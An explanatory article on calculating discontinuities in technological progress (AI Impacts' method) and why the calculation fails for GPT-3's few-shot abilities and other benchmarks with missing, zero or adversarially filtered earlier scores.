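# Newly measured language model abilities that have no prior trend to break

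## Background: language models, benchmarks and years of progress

The size of a technical advance can be measured in years of progress, the time the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If the best score on a test has been rising by two points a year and a new system raises it by ten, that system represents five years of progress. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use this unit to judge whether a new system was a jump or a continuation of the existing trend.

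The calculation depends on earlier scores, which some abilities don't have. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after reading a few worked examples. Hardly anyone had tested earlier models for this ability, so there was no past rate of improvement to compare it with. The calculation gives no number in such cases, and this is easy to misread because the absence of a measured jump can mean either that progress was smooth or that nobody had measured it.

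### Language models and how researchers score them

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives those tokens a higher probability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods in modern AI make use of what pretraining produces.

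Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the quantity behind it, which researchers call the loss. For a text of T tokens,

loss = (1/T) × the sum, over all T tokens, of −log₂(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in eight every time has a loss of three bits and a perplexity of eight, which is no better than a blind choice among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the loss itself, under the name of pretraining loss or log-perplexity.

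A perplexity score covers only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training. He also warns against comparing scores across model families, since models that split text into tokens differently get different scores.

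Fine-tuning is further training of a model on labelled examples of one task (inputs paired with the right answers), which changes the model's weights. The set of examples can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of state-of-the-art models. GPT-3 could learn a task without fine-tuning, from examples in the prompt (the text that a user gives the model), with no change to its weights.

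Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Every model has a value for it, including models that nobody tested on the ability in question. Training compute has grown quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the largest training runs could use 125 times more compute by 2030.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare systems from different years on one scale. The best published score at a given date is the state of the art, and a trend in AI usually means the series of these scores over time. The series can be misleading because some models have trained on a benchmark's questions, a problem known as data contamination. Their inflated scores would look like real gains in a calculation of years of progress.

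### How the calculation works

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, first published in 2019, gives the most fully specified version of the calculation. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence relevant to the future of AI, wrote the method for technologies of every kind, from ships to explosives.

A researcher begins by choosing a metric. There is usually more than one candidate. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, one could count the cotton that a worker gins in a day, or the cost of ginning it, or the number of injuries. The researcher then collects the best known value of the metric at each date and works out a past rate. This is the average progress per year between the last point before the new result and some earlier point:

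past rate = (last value − earlier value) ÷ (years between them)

The earlier point need not be the first on record. If a metric was flat from 1900 until 1967 and then rose steeply, the researcher may judge a result from 1992 against the rate since 1967. The next step is to divide the new gain by the past rate, which gives the years of progress. Last, the researcher subtracts the time that actually passed:

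discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − (years since the last value)

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Subtracting the elapsed years also means that a catch-up to the old trend after stagnation doesn't count as a discontinuity. Suppose the record of 600 units had stood for a century before somebody reached 800. The gain is again worth 100 years of progress, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. People alive at the time might well have experienced the change as sudden, but a discontinuity is a result that comes early, and this one came exactly when the old trend would have reached 800.

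AI researchers apply the same idea to much shorter periods. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In AI Impacts' terms, the progress described in its title would be a discontinuity of a little over six months.

### Trend shapes, thresholds and robustness

The formula above assumes a linear trend, in which the metric grows by the same amount each year. Many technologies grow exponentially, by the same percentage each year, and for these the researcher first takes the logarithm of every value. If the metric in the example had climbed from 590 to 600 units in the five years before the last point, the discontinuity would be 95 years under a linear trend. Under an exponential trend, the metric would have been growing by about 0.34% a year and would have needed about 86 years to reach 800, so the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

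AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. It generally counts curves that do not bend upwards as linear, and usually treats doubtful cases as exponential. These judgments are made by eye and can greatly change the result. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, using the usual linear or exponential trends. If the past trend is instead fitted with a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date, there are no discontinuities of more than ten years.

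AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years, and large if it is at least a hundred. Size alone is a poor guide, though, because a short or noisy record can produce very large figures. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts thinks that ignorance of other early machines could easily explain both. A researcher therefore also judges, without a formula, whether each discontinuity clearly departs from a well-established trend. If it does, the group calls it robust.

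AI Impacts ran the project to learn how common such jumps have been in technology, as a baseline for judging whether AI is likely to see one on the way to human-level ability. It counted 88 substantial discontinuities across 38 trends and traced the large and robust ones to ten events. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are at best a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in technology generally.

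### Long records, short records and missing ones

A long record makes a break in a trend easy to see and measure. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a set of its own code held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so one year at the newer pace equals about seven at the older one. Under AI Impacts' method, the old trend still applies after a single surprising point, and a faster trend generally replaces it only at the third point.

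The record can also be very short, as it was in one of the AI cases the group examined. ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs label photographs, and from 2010 it was the basis of a yearly competition. A program could offer five labels for each image, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports that the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet lowered it to 16.4%, while the next-best team's error rate was 26.2%.

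Two earlier points give one past rate, with nothing to show what shape the trend has. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* handles this by doing the sum on three scales. The raw error rate is the least plausible of them, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than halving an error rate of 2%. The other two, the logarithm of the error rate and its reciprocal, give more weight to improvements when few errors are left. The published error rates are enough to reproduce all three results:

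| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AlexNet falls short of the ten-year threshold on every scale, so AI Impacts does not count it as a substantial discontinuity. The estimate is fragile, since the discontinuity on the raw scale would have been 7.8 years instead of 2.9 if the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%. The ten-year threshold also seems poorly suited to such a young benchmark. On the raw scale, even a program that labelled every image correctly in 2012 would have been 9.75 years ahead of trend, so no entry could have reached the threshold.

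ImageNet had two earlier points, the minimum AI Impacts requires before it assesses a new one. With fewer, there is no prior trend to compare the new point with. A single earlier score is enough to calculate the new gain but not how fast scores had been rising, and without any earlier score even the gain is unknown. The group also leaves out points where it suspects that earlier data are missing, and points whose value is too ambiguous. An excluded point can still help to establish the trend for later ones.

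AI Impacts counts an excluded point neither as a discontinuity nor as a case of smooth progress, so excluding a point does not mean the project found that progress was continuous. The project does sometimes work around sparse data, as it did for the Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858, by using the known sizes of other ships. But this requires a related series, which the standard calculation does not supply.

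## What GPT-3's few-shot results showed and what had been measured before

GPT-3 scored below the record on several of the best-known language benchmarks of 2020, so by AI Impacts' method it counts as no progress on them. But the record-holding models had been trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-3 was given a few dozen at a time. We can't judge whether GPT-3's scores were a jump without knowing how well earlier models did with a few dozen examples, and researchers had published only a handful of such scores.

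### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is the term for doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The user writes out some solved cases in a regular pattern, then an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. In one test, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and had the model recover the original. A shortened prompt in this format would be:

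```
k-o a!l.a = koala
o/b j.e!c-t s = objects
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

The correct answer is "succession". The actual prompts included 100 solved examples, and GPT-3 gave the right word about 67% of the time with them, compared with 8% when it had none.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define the procedure as a choice among candidate answers. Given a question x and candidates y₁ to yₘ, the model's prediction is

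ŷ = the candidate yⱼ with the highest value of f(yⱼ, C, x)

where C is the set of worked examples, with or without an instruction, and f is a score that the model computes, such as the probability of the answer given the text before it. Fine-tuning changes f, because it changes the weights. In-context learning changes only C.

The term "few-shot learning" is older than GPT-3 and can cause confusion. Dong and colleagues point out that in machine learning generally, it refers to methods that adjust a model's weights using a few labelled examples. The GPT-3 paper uses it to mean giving the model examples in the prompt.

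Brown and colleagues tested the model in three settings:

- **Few-shot:** the prompt contains as many worked examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which set the limit.
- **One-shot:** the prompt contains one worked example and a description of the task. People often receive tasks this way, for instance on crowdsourcing sites.
- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains only the description. This can be unfairly hard, since even a person who is asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know what the table should include.

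Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 for future work, so their paper doesn't show what the model would have scored with fine-tuning, which was the usual method at the time.

### Eight models and 42 benchmarks

The researchers trained eight models, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (weights), on 300 billion tokens each. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. The models' design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the previous year.

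For each test question, the researchers drew worked examples at random from the benchmark's training set and placed them before it. On multiple-choice tests, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. On other tests, the model wrote an answer, which they scored with the benchmark's usual measure. Using more examples was usually but not always better, so the researchers, where they could, tried different numbers of examples on a separate set of questions and used the best number for the final test.

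One figure in the paper averages the results on 42 accuracy-based benchmarks. The average rises with model size in all three settings, and fastest in the few-shot setting. Brown and colleagues warn against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark, but individual tests often show the same pattern. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, the smallest model answered 0.6% correctly without examples and 1.7% with 64 of them, while the largest went from 14.6% to 29.9%.

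These curves plot few-shot scores against model size. All eight models come from the same project, so the paper contains a lot of data on how scores grow with size but no yearly rate of improvement.

### GPT-3 against the best earlier systems

The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues list. CoQA and DROP use F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The SuperGLUE score is an average over eight tasks, and the remaining scores are percentages of correct answers.

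| Benchmark | Task | Best earlier score | GPT-3, few-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Eight varied language tasks | 89.0 | 71.8 | −17.2 |
| CoQA | Answer questions in a conversation about a text | 90.7 | 85.0 | −5.7 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending for a story or instructions | 85.6 | 79.3 | −6.3 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions | 44.5 | 29.9 | −14.6 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a text that involve numbers | 89.1 | 36.5 | −52.6 |
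| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 68.0 | 86.4 | +18.4 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 68.0 | 71.2 | +3.2 |

GPT-3 trailed on most of these benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. On WiC, a part of SuperGLUE that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. It beat the record on PIQA, a test of common sense about the physical world, by 82.8% to 79.4%, but Brown and colleagues marked that result as doubtful because 29% of the questions overlapped with the training data.

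Data contamination was a wider concern, since a bug had left some benchmark text in the training data. To measure the effect, the researchers removed every question with a possible overlap and rescored the model. LAMBADA overlapped substantially with the training data, but the score on the remaining questions was within half a point of the original, so contamination does not explain the 18-point lead.

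The prompt format explains more of the 18-point gain. A model that continues a LAMBADA passage may choose a word that fits but does not end the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises, and the worked examples made clear that the answer was exactly one word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot without this format and 86.4% few-shot with it, so roughly ten of the 18 points came with the examples and the new format.

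LAMBADA also had a short record of earlier scores, so the calculation from the previous section works there. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported 63.2% for GPT-2 in February 2019, and Turing-NLG reached 68.0% in early 2020. At that rate of nearly five points a year, GPT-3's gain of 18.4 points would equal almost four years of progress, and the discontinuity would be about three and a half years. This estimate is rough because it rests on two earlier scores. As with AlexNet, the discontinuity could not have reached the ten-year threshold, because even a perfect score would have equaled less than seven years of progress.

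### Best score and score under given conditions

A chart of the best SuperGLUE scores by date shows no progress from GPT-3, because the record was 89.0 both before and after the paper.

BERT-Large, an earlier language model, scored 69.0 on the SuperGLUE benchmark after fine-tuning on its training set of about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt, or 256 across the eight tasks. It beat BERT-Large on four of the tasks, and on two it scored close to the record holder, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters.

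The figure of 256 makes GPT-3 look slightly more data-efficient than it was. For six of the eight tasks, Brown and colleagues drew a new set of 32 examples for each question, so the test as a whole used more labelled data than any single prompt did. GPT-3 still needed far less data about the task, but it had far more general training. Its pretraining used several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while RoBERTa-Large, a model in the same size range as BERT-Large, used roughly 50.

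A chart of best scores also doesn't show which systems could look up outside information. The earlier record holder on TriviaQA was fine-tuned and could look up passages in an index of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 was not fine-tuned and had no lookup. GPT-3 beat that system by 3.2 points, and it beat the best fine-tuned system without lookup, which scored 60.5%, by 10.7 points. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 trailed the fine-tuned system with lookup by 14.6 points and the one without it by 6.7.

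A researcher could instead fix the score and chart the number of labelled examples needed to reach it. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large's overall SuperGLUE score, or fewer than 64 across the eight tasks. BERT-Large was fine-tuned on about 125,000. The comparison is inexact because this GPT-3 result comes from SuperGLUE's development questions and BERT-Large's from the test questions. GPT-3 would appear as a very large jump on this chart, though it does not show up on the chart of best scores. AI Impacts' method starts with choosing a metric, so whether it finds a jump here depends on which metric is chosen.

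Both charts would be correct. The best score is the right measure for somebody who has a large labelled dataset and wants the most accurate system, but the score from a few examples matters more to somebody with a new task and no dataset. In 2020, there was hardly any history of few-example scores, and most of it came from GPT-2.

### What GPT-2 had shown in 2019

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on a range of tasks without fine-tuning it. For two of these tasks, they put worked examples in the prompt. The translation prompt listed English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. The question-answering prompt began with sample questions and answers, which helped the model give the short answers the task required.

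GPT-2 did poorly at both translation and question answering. Researchers score translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French, slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically compiled dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best system that had learned without translated texts scored 33.5. It answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly. The smallest of the four models in the study did no better than the 1.0% scored by a simple program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

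Other tests had no worked examples in the prompt. Given a text and a conversation about it, GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, matching or beating three of the four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Radford and colleagues found, however, that it often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the text. To get summaries, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. The summaries scored 21.4 on a standard measure, barely above the 21.0 for three random sentences from the article. Without the hint the score fell to 15.0, which shows that a few characters in the prompt could change what task the model performed. Radford and colleagues judged the zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice.

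The GPT-2 paper calls all of these results zero-shot, including the three scores that came from prompts with worked examples. Brown and colleagues note that "zero-shot" could mean either that a model's weights did not change or that the model saw no examples. Anyone searching for earlier scores labeled "few-shot" would therefore miss these three.

Four of GPT-2's results have a reasonably close counterpart in the GPT-3 paper:

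| Test | Examples in the prompt? | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (% correct) | Yes | 4.1 | 29.9 |
| English to French (BLEU) | Yes | 5 | 32.6 |
| French to English (BLEU) | Yes | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| CoQA (F1) | No | 55 | 81.5 |

These gains are very large for 15 months, but each row has only one earlier score, so there is no past rate to compare them with.

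The gains also reflect more than better use of examples. Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data and filtered out non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia, and 7% of its words were not in English. Both changes would help on these tests. Natural Questions, for example, relies heavily on details from Wikipedia. There is some evidence that size was not the only cause of the gains. One of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, and with 64 examples it answered 9.7% of Natural Questions correctly, more than twice GPT-2's score.

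Models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, all larger than GPT-2, appeared before GPT-3. They could have provided measurements in between, but Brown and colleagues cite only the GPT-2 paper on in-context learning in language models, and they describe its results as much more limited and not systematic. Before GPT-2 there were only hints. Radford and colleagues mention a 2015 neural conversation model, whose developers reported its answers to factual questions but had no good benchmark to score them with, and a 2018 model that learned to translate names between languages while training to write Wikipedia articles.

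### Tasks with no earlier score

Some of the tests in the GPT-3 paper had no earlier score from any system because Brown and colleagues invented them. They wanted tasks that were unlikely to be in the model's training data, so that it would have to work them out from the prompt.

Ten of the new tests were in arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems each, and only the largest models did well on any of them. Another five were word puzzles, each built from 10,000 common words. GPT-3's scores on the puzzles, in percent, show how much it depended on the examples:

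| Puzzle | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove characters inserted between the letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble a word, first two and last two letters in place | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble a word, first and last letters in place | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

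The puzzle results are some of the paper's best evidence that GPT-3 was learning from the prompt. The model could hardly do the puzzles from a description alone, and they are artificial enough that few web pages are likely to contain them, though Brown and colleagues could not confirm that none did. They also leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and they expect the answer to vary between tasks.

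Other tests had no numerical score. In one, the researchers defined a made-up word, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down really fast, and had GPT-3 use it in a sentence. All five of its sentences were at least plausible, but five examples are too few to count as a measurement.

Two further tests compared GPT-3 with people. GPT-3 correctly answered 65.2% of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where the average applicant had scored 57%. In the other test, people trying to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Comparisons with people are a useful reference point, but they don't show how fast machines had been improving.

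### How researchers received the results

In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern describes "remarkably little interest from researchers" when the GPT-3 paper came out. Gwern saw a qualitative leap that standard benchmarks had largely failed to measure, and argued that nobody would have guessed from scores on tests such as LAMBADA how varied and inventive the model's writing was.

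Other readers took the benchmark scores at face value. Within days of the paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist called the paper disappointing in the post *GPT-3* (2020), arguing that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that its SuperGLUE result was mediocre for a model of its size. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the SuperGLUE score rose when the prompt contained one example instead of none but was fairly flat after that, which is not what one would expect from a model that keeps learning as it reads.

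In the comments, some readers replied that the paper had confirmed a prediction, based on GPT-2, that larger models would become more general. nostalgebraist answered that the few-shot scores varied greatly between tasks, and that on many of them, such as WiC, they had levelled off well below those of fine-tuned systems. One commenter later reported that a user had closed half of the gap on WiC by rewriting the prompt. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings without success, so at least some of their low scores seem to reflect the prompt as well as the model.

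The reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in 2020, also disagreed about how new the result was. One considered a very large network's ability to perform language tasks without fine-tuning "definitely novel" and unforeseen. Another found the method impressive but "not novel per se", since GPT-2 had used it. A third thought the improvements "not that surprising" given how much more data and computing power the model had used. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS acknowledged that GPT-3 was behind the state of the art on most tasks, but considered its strong zero-shot and few-shot performance across so many of them novel. The conference later listed the work as an Outstanding Paper.

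The second reviewer was right that the method already existed, as GPT-2's translation prompts show. But earlier results were little guide to how well it would work in a much larger model. Gwern knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions about what GPT-3 would be able to do.

In a later note on the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but withdrew several points, including the assumption that nobody would use few-shot prompting for practical work. OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 as a service had surprised nostalgebraist. Prompting a model without any task-specific training has since become common, and Dong and colleagues describe in-context learning as a new paradigm for language processing.

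## What the calculation gives when earlier scores are zero or missing

AI Impacts leaves out results with fewer than two earlier points, which excludes most of GPT-3's few-shot scores. Running the formula on these results is still useful because it fails in different ways depending on what is missing. The earlier record can be empty, contain a single score, or consist entirely of zeros. It can also come from a benchmark whose makers chose the questions because current models got them wrong.

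| Earlier record | New gain | Past rate | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | Unknown | Unknown | No result |
| One score | Known | Unknown | No result |
| Two or more scores, all zero | Known | Zero | Infinite |
| Scores on a benchmark built so that current models fail | Distorted | Distorted | A number that partly reflects how the makers chose the questions |

No earlier scores exist for the word puzzles used to test GPT-3. The model recovered 67% of the words that had extra characters inserted, but nobody knows whether the previous year's best system would have recovered 60% or none.

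### A single earlier score: Natural Questions

Before GPT-3, the only score on Natural Questions was GPT-2's 4.1% in February 2019. GPT-3 scored 29.9% in May 2020, a gain of 25.8 points in 1.25 years. Researchers could hardly have produced a second earlier score, since the benchmark was new when OpenAI tested GPT-2 on it.

The earlier scores in the rest of this example are therefore invented. Suppose a language model had scored 0% in June 2018, the month in which OpenAI released the first GPT model. That is eight months before GPT-2, so:

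past rate = (4.1 − 0) ÷ 0.667 = 6.15 points a year

years of progress = (29.9 − 4.1) ÷ 6.15 = 4.2

discontinuity = 4.2 − 1.25 = about 2.9 years

If the zero dates from February 2016 instead, the same sum gives almost 18 years. The table adds some other invented scores.

| Invented earlier score | Trend | Past rate | Years of progress | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% in June 2018 | Linear | 6.15 points a year | 4.2 | 2.9 |
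| 0% in February 2016 | Linear | 1.37 points a year | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| 1% in June 2018 | Linear | 4.65 points a year | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 1% in June 2018 | Exponential | × 8.3 a year | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 0.1% in June 2018 | Exponential | × 263 a year | 0.4 | −0.9 |

The two zeros are compatible. If the best language model of June 2018 scored 0%, the best one of February 2016 almost certainly would have too. Yet each extra year between the zero and GPT-2 adds about 6.3 years to the discontinuity. A zero from April 2017 or earlier passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and one from the start of 2003 gives a discontinuity of about a hundred years. AI Impacts may skip a flat stretch when calculating a past rate, which is a reason to use the most recent zero. But its date depends on when somebody last ran the test, not on how fast the ability was improving.

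A score of 1% is a reasonable guess for 2018, because the smallest version of GPT-2, which was about as large as the first GPT model, did no better than that. With a linear trend, GPT-3 is then 4.3 years ahead. With an exponential trend, scores would have grown 8.3-fold each year and reached 58% by May 2020, which makes GPT-3 about four months late. The exponential trend could not have lasted, since it passes 100% in August 2020. AI Impacts usually treats doubtful cases as exponential, but two points fit a straight line and an exponential curve equally well, and whether GPT-3 was early or late depends on which is used.

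Exponential trends also give strange results near zero. Lowering the invented score from 1% to 0.1% puts GPT-3 further behind the trend, even though it makes the models of 2018 look weaker, because the climb to GPT-2's 4.1% becomes steeper in percentage terms. As the earlier score approaches zero, the result approaches −1.25 years, which would mean that the old trend needed no time to produce GPT-3's gain. At exactly zero there is no exponential trend, because no growth rate can turn zero into 4.1.

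The test conditions also affect the result, though less than the invented point does. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 23.0% on Natural Questions with one example in the prompt. Using that score with the zero from June 2018 lowers the discontinuity from 2.9 years to 1.8 years.

### Several earlier scores, all at the floor

If both earlier scores are zero, the record has the two earlier points that AI Impacts requires, but the past rate of progress is zero. Suppose the best score on some test was 0% in 2017 and 2018, then 30% in 2019. Dividing the 30-point gain by a rate of zero gives infinite years of progress. A score of 1% in 2019 would have given the same result, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement was slight or huge.

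If we replace a zero with a very small number, our choice of number determines the result. Setting the 2018 score to 0.1% gives a discontinuity of 298 years, while setting it to 0.01% gives 2,998 years.

On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing. The problem is easier to miss here because the formula usually gives an ordinary-looking number. ANLI, a benchmark in the GPT-3 paper, has three possible answers: one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing therefore gives about 33%. In ANLI's first round, with examples in the prompt, the paper's seven smaller models scored between 30.9% and 33.5%, and GPT-3 scored 36.8%.

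If the eight models had come out one year apart, in order of size, the sixth and seventh models' scores of 33.1% and 33.3% would give a rate of 0.2 points a year, putting GPT-3 16.5 years ahead of trend. If we measure from the fifth model, which scored 33.5%, the past rate is negative and the formula gives a meaningless result. The differences between the smaller models' scores are probably noise, and so is any rate calculated from them.

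### What a zero score proves

A model that scores 0% on a test may still be able to answer some questions of that kind. A zero is stronger evidence that it can't when the test has more questions.

If a model's true success rate is p, and its success on one question is independent of its success on the others, the chance that it fails all n questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because for small p the expression is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Any higher success rate would give zero successes less than 5% of the time. So if there are no successes in n tries, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

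| Questions, all failed | The true success rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A zero on 30 questions is weak evidence. A model with GPT-2's success rate of 4.1% would fail all 30 about 28% of the time, but it would practically never fail 2,000 in a row.

In the Natural Questions example, the result depends on how many questions the earlier model was tested on. If the invented zero from June 2018 came from 30 questions, that model might already have been as good as GPT-2. There may then have been no progress between the two, so the size of the discontinuity has no upper limit. If the zero came from 2,000 questions, the true score was almost certainly between 0% and 0.15%. A linear trend then puts GPT-3 between 2.9 and 3.1 years ahead, while an exponential trend puts it roughly 0.8 to 1.25 years behind. More questions make the earlier score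 more precise, but we would still have to choose between a linear and an exponential trend.

Brown and colleagues used large enough tests for their zeros to be informative. Without examples in the prompt, each of the seven smaller models got all 2,000 five-digit addition problems wrong, so each one's true rate was probably below 0.15%. The large tests also revealed abilities that a small test would probably have missed. With 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 restored 0.44% of 10,000 words spelled backwards. At that rate, it would score zero on a 30-word test about 88% of the time.

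The bound applies only to the test as the researchers ran it, with the same kind of questions and the same prompt. On WiC, the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the seven smaller models scored 0% without examples. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The zeros almost certainly come from the required answer format, and asking more questions would not have revealed that.

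### Humanity's Last Exam

Zeros and near-zeros are common on new benchmarks because their makers often want questions that current models can't answer. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular older benchmark of academic knowledge, which left little room to measure further progress.

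Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, and a $500,000 prize pool rewarded the best ones. Contributors had to test each question on leading models before submitting it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview attempted only those without images.

The rule required all the models to get a question wrong if its answer was a short text or number. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options.

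The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that passed this filter. Human reviewers then chose the final set in two rounds. The launch scores were low:

| Model | Used in the filter? | Score at launch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 |
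| o1 | Yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without images) | No | 8.5 |
| o3-mini (questions without images) | No | 13.4 |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low "partially by design" and warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The same models did very well on older academic tests, so a score of 3% here means that the questions became too hard for most of the models, not that the models were just beginning to answer academic questions.

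### The effect of choosing questions that models fail

The four models in the filter had already failed nearly all of these questions, yet they answered between 2.7% and 8.0% of them correctly at launch. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness. A model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, so some questions pass the filter only because the models happened to get them wrong on that try.

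Suppose five models each have a 20% chance of answering any given question correctly, and the makers of a benchmark keep only the questions that all five fail on one try each. About a third of the questions (0.8⁵) will remain. The models' recorded score on those questions is zero. If the same models try them again, they will score about 20%, because their chance on each question never changed.

| Each model's chance of a correct answer | Share of questions that survive the filter | Score when the same models try again |
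|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 77% | 5% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |

Treating the filter as the first test and the retest as the second gives a rise from 0% to 20% without any progress. This can create a false jump or hide a real one. If the retest takes place six months after the filter, the calculated past rate is 40 points a year. If a much better model then scores 60% a year after the retest, its gain of 40 points matches that rate, and the discontinuity is zero.

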